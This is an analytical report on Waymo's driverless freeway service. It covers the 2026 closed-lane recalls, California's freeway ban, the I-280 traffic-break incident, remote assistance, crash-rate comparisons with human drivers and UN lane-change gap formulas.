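The car in Austin had already begun its turn, so neither continuing nor waiting was safe until somebody cleared a space. A merging car could face the same problem if it stopped halfway across a lane line because its software no longer rated the gap as safe. On a freeway, nobody would have time to scan a code, because a car approaching at 30 metres a second from 500 metres away would arrive in about 17 seconds.

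## Waymo's year on freeways and California's ban

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. A year later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The cars had repeatedly driven into lanes closed for construction, and one had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. The closed-lane errors matter for merging because a car has to know which lanes are open before it can choose a gap in one, though the DMV didn't cite any misjudged gaps.

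### How the service began

Waymo introduced freeway driving in stages, as Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* describes. At first its cars used freeways only with a safety driver. In 2024 it began driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, initially for employees. In November 2025 it opened freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. It added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

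A video can show that a car is able to merge, but not how often it merges badly. To judge that, an outsider would need to know which gaps the cars accepted, how hard the drivers behind them braked, and how often a car ran out of ramp before finding a gap. Neither Waymo's June recall filing nor its press statements about the ban include any of these figures. The public evidence from this year therefore shows where the cars drove but almost nothing about how they merged.

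### Why a closed lane can look like a good gap

Waymo described the spring's failures in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 17 June. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway trips. According to the filing, Waymo had already imposed and lifted some restrictions before the May pause, which news reports usually count as the year's first.

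According to Waymo, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The filing doesn't list the other hazards. A planner that weighs one danger against another can make this kind of mistake even when its sensors work properly. If the penalty for crossing a line of cones is too low, the planner may select a path through them to avoid a slow truck.

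A gap-acceptance rule offers no protection against entering a closed lane. The rule accepts a space if no other car will reach it too soon, and a closed lane may have no cars in it. The closed lane can therefore look better than any gap in an open one. The software has to recognise the closure and rule the lane out before it compares gaps.

The Phoenix closures should have been easier to avoid. The filing calls them pre-planned, so a person who knew about them could have kept the fleet off those ramps hours earlier, without having to judge any traffic. The Bay Area cars were already on the freeway and had to interpret the cones as they reached them.

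At least one passenger recognised a road closure. Elliot Slade told CBS News that on a trip in May he could see construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. Police chased it, and it eventually left the highway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo began to install new software on 16 June. In its amended filing of 2 July, Waymo wrote that the software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" if a car entered a construction zone. Waymo didn't explain in the filing what the remote staff could now do.

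According to the filing, freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, but Holt (2026) did not report the return until 29 July, in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The earlier date may refer to trips without paying passengers, though neither source explains the difference.

### Eleven more closed lanes

The new software didn't end the problem. Waymo filed another recall on 19 November and announced it the next day. It covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The table compares it with the June recall.

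| | June recall | November recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 3,871 | 4,488 |
| Events listed | 13 | 11 |
| Period | 11 April to 18 May (38 days) | 1 October to 9 November (40 days) |
| Most events on one day | 7 | At least 3 |
| Remedy | New software and operating procedures | No driverless freeway trips while Waymo develops a fix |

The totals are similar, but they don't establish whether the June software helped. Waymo had more cars in the autumn and had added freeway service in Austin, and it had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period. The rate of these events fell by more than two-thirds if its cars drove three times as many freeway miles in the autumn, but hardly changed if the mileage was the same. Assessing the software would require the number of freeway miles in each period or, better still, the number of closures that the cars passed correctly.

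The events also came in clusters, with 18 of the 24 falling on four days: five cars on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November. In the best-known cluster, which the DMV dates to 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same cones, whereas one human driver's mistake usually doesn't lead the next driver to repeat it.

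When incidents cluster, people at the company may be able to prevent later ones even if they are too late for the first car. Suppose a Waymo reaches a badly marked closure every four minutes and each one drives in. If staff take 15 minutes to notice the problem and close that stretch of freeway to the fleet, four cars will enter. If they take three minutes, only one will. These numbers are invented, but in a case like this, a person who has minutes to act can prevent most of a cluster without approving individual manoeuvres.

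Waymo tried to limit its cars' exposure to closed lanes before the ban. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, gives the chronology from the November filing. On 6 November, Waymo changed where its cars could operate to make them less likely to enter areas with closed lanes. On 9 November, three more cars entered a construction zone marked with cones. Waymo added restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

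The dates are somewhat uncertain. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, puts the Burlingame closure in the previous week, which fits 9 November better than 5 November, but the DMV's exact date is probably more reliable. Either way, the filing places three of the events after Waymo's first attempt to restrict the cars.

### The traffic break on I-280

On 6 November a Waymo encountered a different kind of closure on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a traffic break run by the California Highway Patrol. Hogan describes traffic breaks from experience in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. One or more patrol cars join the freeway with their lights on and zigzag slowly across the lanes so that nobody can pass. This clears a stretch of road ahead, where officers can remove debris or deal with a crash.

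According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), video shows the Waymo driving past the traffic that the officers were holding. It then tried to overtake the patrol cars, and was indicating for part of that time. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. Several officers had to block it with their cars before it stayed back.

An empty road beyond a few slow vehicles normally means that overtaking is safe. A planner that treated the patrol car as an ordinary slow driver would register the large gap ahead of it as a good reason to overtake. This may be what happened, but neither Waymo nor the police have publicly established the cause. Hogan admits that his first traffic break confused him too, but he slowed down because a police car swerving in front of him with its lights on was obviously a signal not to speed past.

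Hogan argues more broadly that driving is social behaviour, in which people signal their intentions and respond to others, often without any written rule. In his example of merging, a driver who wants to push into a lane may signal this by riding close to the lane marking. The I-280 event resembles a merge more than the construction-zone events do, because in a traffic break, as in a merge, the software has to infer another driver's intention from how their car moves. However, misinterpreting a rare police manoeuvre is weak evidence that the software misinterprets ordinary drivers, whom it encounters on every trip.

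The June fix may also have been too narrow for this event. Waymo described the fix as improving the software's response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. On I-280, the officers were clearing debris from an ordinary stretch of freeway.

Waymo's other November recall concerned police control at intersections. In May, an officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle, Tiền Phong reports. The software had recognised the signal but stopped following it while the officer was out of sight. Uber's system in Tempe had a comparable weakness because it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Waymo finished updating its software for this fault on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo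 recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### The DMV's reasons and Waymo's reply

On 11 November, the DMV issued an order that bars Waymo from carrying passengers or testing on California's freeways without a human driver in the car. The order, issued under rules the DMV had adopted in April, became public on 17 November. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the driverless cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. He also told KQED that the latest events came after the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the events of 18 May.

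The order has no end date. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road conditions, and the DMV will then decide whether they may return.

Waymo went further than California required. Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the company stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets on 11 November. It still tests on freeways with what it calls trained autonomous specialists behind the wheel. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) mentions these tests only outside California, although an order against driverless operation would seem to allow them inside the state too.

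Waymo replied that the US 101 events caused no injuries or collisions. It called them "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It described the recalls as standard steps in validating and refining its technology (Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

A rough calculation supports the word "isolated". Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week. If one trip in ten used a freeway, that would be about 286,000 freeway trips during the 40 days covered by the November recall, or one closed-lane event for every 26,000. The one-in-ten share is a guess, but the events would be rare at any plausible share. Waymo also reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, and some people drive into closed lanes too, so these events don't show that Waymo's cars are worse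 drivers than people overall.

With only 11 events, the absence of collisions is weak evidence that the risk was low. Even if each event had carried a 24 per cent chance of a collision, there would have been about a one-in-twenty chance of no collisions at all. The true risk was probably much lower, since the cars can detect and avoid people and vehicles. But workers behind cones reasonably assume that traffic won't come through, so they may stand or walk where they never would on an open road.

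The DMV has the stronger case on the main point, that the earlier fix hadn't worked well enough. Waymo had identified the fault, recalled the cars and returned to the freeways, and its cars then entered closed lanes again. A company can fairly ask a regulator to tolerate a rare error while it works on a solution, but that request is harder to grant after the company has deployed one. The DMV could have barred Waymo only from areas near planned roadworks, but Waymo had tried a similar measure on 6 November and it failed within three days.

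The ban has drawbacks for safety as well as convenience. Some Waymo trips in California that would have used a freeway now use surface streets, which have more intersections, cyclists and pedestrians. The DMV's public statements don't compare the risks of freeways and surface streets. If closed lanes are a small part of the danger on freeways, moving trips to city streets could increase injuries. The ban is easier to defend as a temporary measure, until Waymo can show that a new fix works, than as a permanent one.

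### What remote staff could have done

Nobody has publicly established whether remote staff had any part in these events. The June filing doesn't record whether any of the 13 cars requested help, and Waymo's press statements about the November events don't mention remote staff. Freedom Bunker reports that the Highway Patrol said it had no communication with the company about the I-280 incident. That rules out a call between officers and Waymo's staff, but a remote agent could still have exchanged messages with the car.

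The causes Waymo gave suggest that remote assistance would often have come too late or not at all. Waymo's software sends a question when something prompts it, such as uncertainty about which lane some cones close. If the software fails to recognise a construction zone, nothing prompts a question, and an agent can't correct a decision that the software makes confidently without asking. If the software detected the cones but gave priority to another hazard, the car may have had to move immediately.

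A request might still have helped if the software had been uncertain early enough. An agent who saw signs and a line of cones could have told the car that the lane was closed, and that advice would have stayed correct for hours. On I-280, an agent who recognised the traffic break could have told the car to stay behind the patrol cars. Asking for help was easier there in one way than on an open freeway, because the car could have slowed down while it waited, which was what the officers wanted.

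Once a car is inside a closed lane, an agent could also help it stop in a suitable place or suggest a way out. The amended filing of 2 July implies that Waymo expanded this kind of help. But unless workers or police hold back the traffic beside the cones, the car may have to merge from a standstill to get out. The agent can judge whether the opening between the cones is wide enough to drive through, but the software still has to choose the gap in traffic.

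Officers on the road were best placed to act on 6 November, but they had no quick way to instruct the car. In the Austin ambulance incident, an officer could walk up to a stationary Waymo and scan a code, whereas officers on I-280 had to block a moving Waymo with their own car. A direct line from the Highway Patrol to Waymo would let an officer ask the company to slow all its cars on that stretch. Even a minute's delay might be acceptable if officers called before starting the traffic break.

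### Stopping for help at freeway speed

When a self-driving car can't interpret the road ahead on a city street, it can usually slow down, stop and wait for advice. Stopping on a freeway takes much more distance and leaves the car in more danger. The table is based on assumed values. A reply takes ten seconds, and the car brakes at 3 m/s² and later accelerates at 2 m/s². The driver behind takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s².

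| | Street, 11 m/s (25 mph) | Freeway, 30 m/s (67 mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered while waiting for a reply | 110 m | 300 m |
| Distance the car then needs to stop | 20 m | 150 m |
| Distance the driver behind needs to stop | 32 m | 135 m |
| Distance the car needs to regain its speed | 30 m | 225 m |

A car on the freeway must therefore send its question 450 metres before a closure to get an answer while it still has room to stop. On the street, 130 metres is enough. Cameras may not be able to make out a pattern of cones from 450 metres, especially at night or behind a truck. Advance warning signs and a map of planned closures can help.

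Waymo's June software slows the car early when it detects a possible construction zone, which gives the car more time. But if the car slows from 30 to 20 metres a second while traffic behind continues at 30, a 100-metre gap closes in ten seconds. Slowing early is a good precaution when traffic is slowing anyway, but in fast traffic a false alarm could cause the kind of crash the software is meant to prevent.

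Stopping in a live lane is worse. In the example, the driver behind needs 135 metres to stop, and may not notice in time if they are looking at a phone or following a tall van. Once the answer arrives, the car also has to accelerate from a standstill to freeway speed, whereas at an intersection it can move off into a gap in slow traffic.

The shoulder is safer, if there is one and the car can reach it. In construction zones, crews sometimes close the shoulder or open it to traffic. A vehicle on the shoulder still has to be visible. Federal regulators recently allowed driverless trucks to use cab-mounted warning beacons when they stop there, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Todd Spencer, who leads an association of independent truck drivers, criticised the exemption as a relaxation of safety standards.

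A car that requests human help before it enters the freeway avoids these problems, because it can wait on a side street or take another route. The cars that passed closure signs in Phoenix could have done this, but it would have helped the Bay Area cars less, because they reached the cones after joining the traffic.

### Putting a driver back in the seat

Under California's order, Waymo can use the state's freeways only with a human at the wheel. That person can respond at once, without waiting for a request from the software or stopping the car. Safety drivers are also better suited to dealing with closed lanes than with most other hazards. Signs, cones and flashing lights are conspicuous (Slade noticed them from the passenger seat), and a driver often sees them well before the car has to choose a lane.

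The difficulty is that the driver would seldom be needed. At one closed-lane event for every 26,000 freeway trips, a safety driver who made 20 such trips a shift would encounter one about every 1,300 shifts, or once in five years of full-time work. The driver would have to stay alert through the uneventful trips in between, which Rafaela Vasquez failed to do in Tempe after 19 minutes. Attention monitoring and short shifts should help Waymo's specialists do better.

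Safety drivers can also provide the missing evidence on merges. Each time one of them takes over on a ramp, Waymo can record the gap the software had chosen, how the car behind responded and how much lane was left. It could also test its new software against closures and traffic breaks on a closed track, where engineers can stage them as often as they like. The DMV has asked for proof about construction zones and emergency vehicles, which is reasonable given why it banned the cars. In its public statements, it has not asked Waymo to show how its cars merge.

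Rivers reports that Waymo was still working on a fix for the closed-lane fault at the end of November. The cars may return to the freeways once it has one, but the fix won't by itself provide new evidence about how well they choose gaps.

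## Waymo's crash record and what it says about removing the driver

California put human drivers back in Waymo's cars on freeways because the cars kept entering closed lanes. But on ordinary streets, the company's crash record is the strongest argument for removing the driver. In five metropolitan areas, its driverless cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. If the difference is real and holds elsewhere, requiring a human driver will lead to more deaths.

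### The figures to June 2026

On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The latest edition covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The counts below are approximations calculated from the page's percentages.

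| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

In February 2026 Waymo was still quoting a 90 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles, the mileage that CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives for data to September 2025. The reduction then rose to 92 per cent at 170.7 million miles, and Waymo reported 94 per cent at 220 million.

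These percentages are based on very few serious crashes. The edition to December 2025 also implies about three, so the later improvement comes from 100 million more miles with no serious crash added to the count. The count may be incomplete, because Waymo counts a serious injury only after obtaining the police report and lists the case as "unknown" until then. With three crashes where 58 were expected, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85 to 99 per cent. If three more cases turned out to be serious, the estimated reduction would fall only to 90 per cent.

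The reduction varies by type of crash. This table covers the main types of crash with a reported injury.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
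| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier one | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Waymo's researchers use police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties, excluding freeways. They set out the method in peer-reviewed papers. The most recent, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles, and Waymo's summary gives the same 96 per cent reduction in injury crashes at intersections. Reviewers assessed the method but not each new edition of the figures. However, Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage so that others can repeat the calculation.

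The method counts crashed vehicles, because a collision between two cars is one crash but involves two drivers. If each driver had driven 100 miles, there would be one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver would have crashed once in 100. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile makes Waymo look almost twice as bad as it should.

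People also fail to report many crashes to the police. Federal researchers estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

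Adjusting for where the cars drive can matter more. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is three. A robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of five. If the fleet crashes twice per million miles, its rate is 60 per cent lower than that of human drivers on the same mix of roads, but only 33 per cent lower than the citywide average. Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing each city into small areas and weighting the human crash rate in each by how much its cars drive there.

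Waymo can't do the same for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. This probably makes its cars look worse than they should. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo says its fleet does about four times as much of its driving overnight as the average person, and crash rates are higher then.

A confidence interval covers only chance variation in the number of crashes, not errors in these adjustments. Waymo acknowledges that it has no straightforward way to calculate an interval for the correction for unreported crashes.

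### An independent count

The best check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took a different approach to unreported crashes. They read the companies' federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand. Only 22 per cent of the 736 incidents, which involved several companies, met or possibly met this standard.

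For Waymo's driverless cars, that left 64 crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, also excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

The two teams disagree much more about San Francisco. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study's is 1.27. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes only lowers its figure to about 4.6. The IIHS team averaged over an urban area that includes Oakland and other places where Waymo's cars didn't drive at the time, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the busy streets its cars use. Waymo's latest injury rate in San Francisco is still 47 per cent lower than the IIHS benchmark. The finding that Waymo's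 cars have a lower injury rate than human drivers therefore holds with either benchmark, but the 90 per cent reduction that Waymo reports for San Francisco depends heavily on its choice of benchmark.

The study classified crashes independently, but it relied on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily, since no national rule requires companies to report it. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but says the federal monitoring system needs improvement.

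### Objections to the comparison

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) collects several criticisms of Waymo, including that it reported 797 crashes to the federal government in six months. That number is less alarming than it sounds, because federal reports include very minor contact and a growing fleet will have more crashes even if its crash rate falls. Waymo replies that in 41 per cent of its reported vehicle collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

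Other critics object to comparing a new car full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, and argue that the result mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo estimates that such braking halves the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and that these are about a quarter of all crashes. On those figures, the braking alone would prevent about one crash in eight, far too few to explain an 82 per cent reduction. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo also compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with those for recent human-driven cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injuries.

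Those were liability claims, so the study also provides some evidence about fault. Waymo's crash rates count crashes regardless of fault, which lawyers and courts decide case by case. Teoh and colleagues judged that the driverless Waymo was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in five more. Their judgments call for caution because they relied on descriptions written by the companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) identified 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. A language model given only the companies' descriptions identified seven of them.

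Jang therefore used the contact records to analyse the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless cars, most of them Waymos. The automated car ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another driver ran into it from behind. Human drivers hit the vehicle ahead as often as they are hit from behind. This supports the claim that the automated cars seldom hit others, although a car that brakes abruptly may cause some of the crashes in which others hit it.

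Empty cars also distort the comparison. About half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS study's crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang found that 28 per cent of crashes involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. When the automated car was occupied, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, fell by as much as injuries.

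Empty trips also increase the miles driven per passenger. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its injury crashes per mile with a passenger would be twice the published rate. That doubled rate would still be 64 per cent below the benchmark for human drivers.

Koopman, the safety engineer who objects to Waymo's account of remote assistance, has argued that companies can use summary figures as public relations to play down unusual failures and traffic jams, Infobae reports. Waymo also publishes its raw crash data, which partly answers his objection, but crash data doesn't include incidents where a car blocks an ambulance without hitting anything.

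### Lane changes, merges and freeways

None of these analyses gives a crash rate for freeways, merges, lane changes or cut-ins. The closest category is sideways contact, where Waymo had 12 injury crashes instead of the expected 68, a reduction with a confidence interval of about 69 to 91 per cent. Teoh and colleagues counted nine sideswipes of any severity, 77 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had.

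This is encouraging, but most of these crashes may have had little to do with how the car chose a gap. In 65 per cent of the same-direction sideswipes that Jang examined, the driverless car was stopped at impact, compared with 6 per cent for human-driven cars. A low rate of such crashes mostly reflects how often other drivers scrape a stopped car, and doesn't show how well the software moves into a lane at speed.

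A bad merge could also be counted as a front-to-rear crash, if a Waymo pulls into a gap that is too short and the driver behind hits it. Waymo's advantage is smallest in this category. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymos 40 per cent less often than into human-driven cars, but the interval runs from 65 per cent less often to 3 per cent more. The comparison leaves out crashes in which the driver behind swerves to avoid the Waymo and hits a third car, because nothing touched the Waymo. Police records also leave out human drivers who cause crashes this way, so the omission is fair to both sides, but it hides a type of harm that matters at a merge.

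Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison and plans to publish one later. The IIHS study covers a period before Waymo's driverless cars used freeways. Much of the benefit on city streets comes from large reductions in crashes at intersections and with pedestrians, which have little bearing on freeways, where there are no intersections and almost no pedestrians.

### Counting deaths

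Saving lives is the main reason for removing the driver, and deaths are the hardest outcome to measure. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), human drivers in the United States have had about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014. The death rate is similar, and 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles is a reasonable value for the calculation.

If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the probability of none in M miles is

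P = e^(−rM)

Suppose a fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers. To find the distance at which a record without any deaths would be only 5 per cent likely, set P to 0.05:

M = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

If human drivers have 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is no worse than they are. Waymo passed 250 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. Over 271.3 million miles, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have 3.3 deaths on average and a 4 per cent chance of none.

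The test becomes harder to pass after a single death, and it also depends on which human rate it uses. The national rate includes rural roads and freeways. On the streets in the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, regardless of fault. Waymo's cars would be counted the same way.

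| Fatal events so far | Miles needed at 1.2 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 395 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 525 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 646 million | 352 million |

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports up to December 2024. But Waymo had driven only 50 million miles by then. Human drivers would have averaged about one fatal crash over that distance, so finding none meant little. Since then, Waymo has counted fatal and serious-injury crashes together, and it says it doesn't have enough miles to assess deaths separately. Its total is about three, so no more than three of the crashes it has counted were fatal. Judged against the local rate, Waymo would pass with one fatal crash and narrowly fail with two, but the published totals don't show how many there were.

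Passing would also show only that the cars are no worse than people. To show that they halve the death rate, a fleet with no deaths would need to drive twice as far. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, and it is reasonable to expect deaths to fall too, since many of the same crashes cause both. But a 95 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes doesn't establish that deaths would fall by as much.

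### What the record leaves open about human help

An earlier version of this calculation, which *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) attributes to Smith, put the requirement for 99 per cent confidence at 300 million miles driven without human assistance or a fatal crash. Waymo's cars don't meet the condition on human assistance, because they can request advice from remote staff. Their crash record therefore reflects the work of both the software and the remote staff, and Waymo calls remote assistance "part of the reason Waymo has been able to scale its operations safely".

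Remote agents reply too slowly to prevent a collision that is a second away, so the software deserves most of the credit for avoiding those. We don't know how many crashes the agents prevent by explaining confusing scenes. If their answers prevent one injury crash every two million miles, Waymo's injury crash rate without them would rise from 0.67 to 1.17 per million miles, still 69 per cent below the human benchmark. The published record would look the same if their answers prevented none. Waymo could estimate the agents' effect by replaying past requests in simulation without their replies, but it hasn't disclosed how often a reply changes what a car does.

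The comparison also omits what many supporters of oversight want, which is the same software driving with a trained person at the wheel. Waymo's cars may be safer than ordinary drivers but less safe than they would be with a safety driver, even though people are poor at monitoring a reliable machine. In the IIHS study, automated vehicles supervised only by a safety driver struck the other party in one of 41 crashes that people might have reported to the police, compared with 11 of 64 for driverless Waymos. Safety drivers may have braked in time to avoid hitting others but been unable to stop others from hitting them. But the supervised cars came from several companies and drove an unknown distance, so the difference is worth investigating but doesn't measure how much a safety driver adds.

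### Failures that an average can hide

When thousands of cars run the same software, one fault can affect many of them at once. Suppose such a failure happens on average once in two billion miles, or about once in ten years at Waymo's recent mileage. There would be an 87 per cent chance that it hadn't happened yet, in which case the crash record would show no sign of it.

A single failure would have to cause about 400 serious-injury crashes, or roughly one for every ten cars in a fleet of 4,000, to raise Waymo's long-run rate to the benchmark for human drivers. The average is therefore good evidence that the cars reduce harm overall. However, a city also has to consider whether its hospitals and emergency services could cope with dozens of serious crashes in one evening, which would strain them far more than the same number spread over ten years.

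The average also combines different versions of the software. Waymo defends this as normal practice in safety research because dividing the miles would leave too few for each version. But the release that led its cars to drive past school buses in 2025 caused no known collisions, so the fault didn't appear in the crash rate. At about 100 million miles every six months, a new version would need about 15 months without a death to pass the test at the national rate. Waymo has changed its software several times in less time, so engineers and regulators need other evidence to decide whether a new release is safe.

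## Legal rules on safe gaps and human approval

Crash rates take years to collect and can't show whether a particular merge was acceptable. Lawmakers have to decide in advance how much room a car needs, and who must approve a merge or take responsibility if it goes wrong. For human drivers, they have mostly relied on general standards. California's Vehicle Code allows a driver to change lanes only with "reasonable safety" and after signalling. German drivers may do so only if they can rule out endangering anyone else. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers joining a motorway should give priority to the traffic already on it and match its speed. Although a court can apply these standards after a crash, engineers have to turn them into numbers.

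### The UN formula

Many countries, including Britain, Japan and the members of the European Union, approve new types of car against shared United Nations regulations. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify their vehicles against federal standards, none of which sets a minimum gap for changing lanes.

*UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) covers steering, including driver assistance that changes lanes after the driver switches on the indicator. The system must cancel the lane change if it detects a critical situation before the manoeuvre begins, which is when a front tyre touches the lane marking. A situation is critical if a vehicle approaching in the target lane would have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, starting 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins, to keep a gap of at least the distance the lane-changing car travels in one second.

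The smallest gap that passes the test is

S = (v′ − v)·t + (v′ − v)² / 2a + v·g

where v is the speed of the car changing lanes, v′ is the speed of the approaching vehicle (counted as 130 km/h if it is faster), t is 0.4 seconds, a is 3 metres per second squared and g is one second. The first term is the distance the approaching vehicle gains before it brakes, and the second is what it gains while braking down to the other car's speed. The third is the space that must remain.

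For a car at 22 metres a second with another approaching at 30, the calculation is

8 × 0.4 + 8² / 6 + 22 × 1 = 3.2 + 10.7 + 22 = 35.9 metres

The approaching car covers that distance in 1.2 seconds. In randomly spaced traffic of 1,200 cars an hour moving at 30 metres a second, the next car back is at least that far away about two-thirds of the time.

Tang and Hu's method, described earlier, is far stricter than the UN formula. For speeds of 25 and 30 metres a second, they required a total gap of 7.9 seconds, while the UN formula requires 31 metres behind the merging car, or about one second. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the UN formula covers only the space behind. But Tang and Hu also allowed for both cars braking to a halt, whereas the UN formula assumes that the merging car keeps going and the driver behind brakes moderately. The regulation therefore determines how far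 a designer may rely on other drivers to make room.

### What the formula assumes about the driver behind

Few drivers can start braking within 0.4 seconds of something happening. The later UN regulations allow this short a delay only if the car has been moving sideways for at least a second before it touches the line, with the approaching vehicle fully in view of its sensors. Otherwise the delay is 1.4 seconds, and the gap in the example rises from 36 to 44 metres. The shorter delay is presumably allowed because a driver who can see the car drifting across has already had a second to react.

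A slower reaction uses up the margin before it causes a crash. If the driver behind starts 35.9 metres back and takes two seconds to brake after the merging car's tyre touches the line, the gap shrinks to about 9 metres, or 0.4 seconds of travel, but the cars don't touch. If the driver doesn't brake at all and the merging car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, their speeds match after four seconds with about 20 metres between them.

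The formula does not protect against a driver who speeds up to close the gap. If both cars accelerate at the same rate, the one behind keeps gaining 8 metres a second and hits the other after about four and a half seconds. The planners that test a driver's reaction before committing to a merge address this danger. A car could pass the UN test and still choose the wrong gap, as a car following a fixed three-second rule would have done in Liu and colleagues' simulation.

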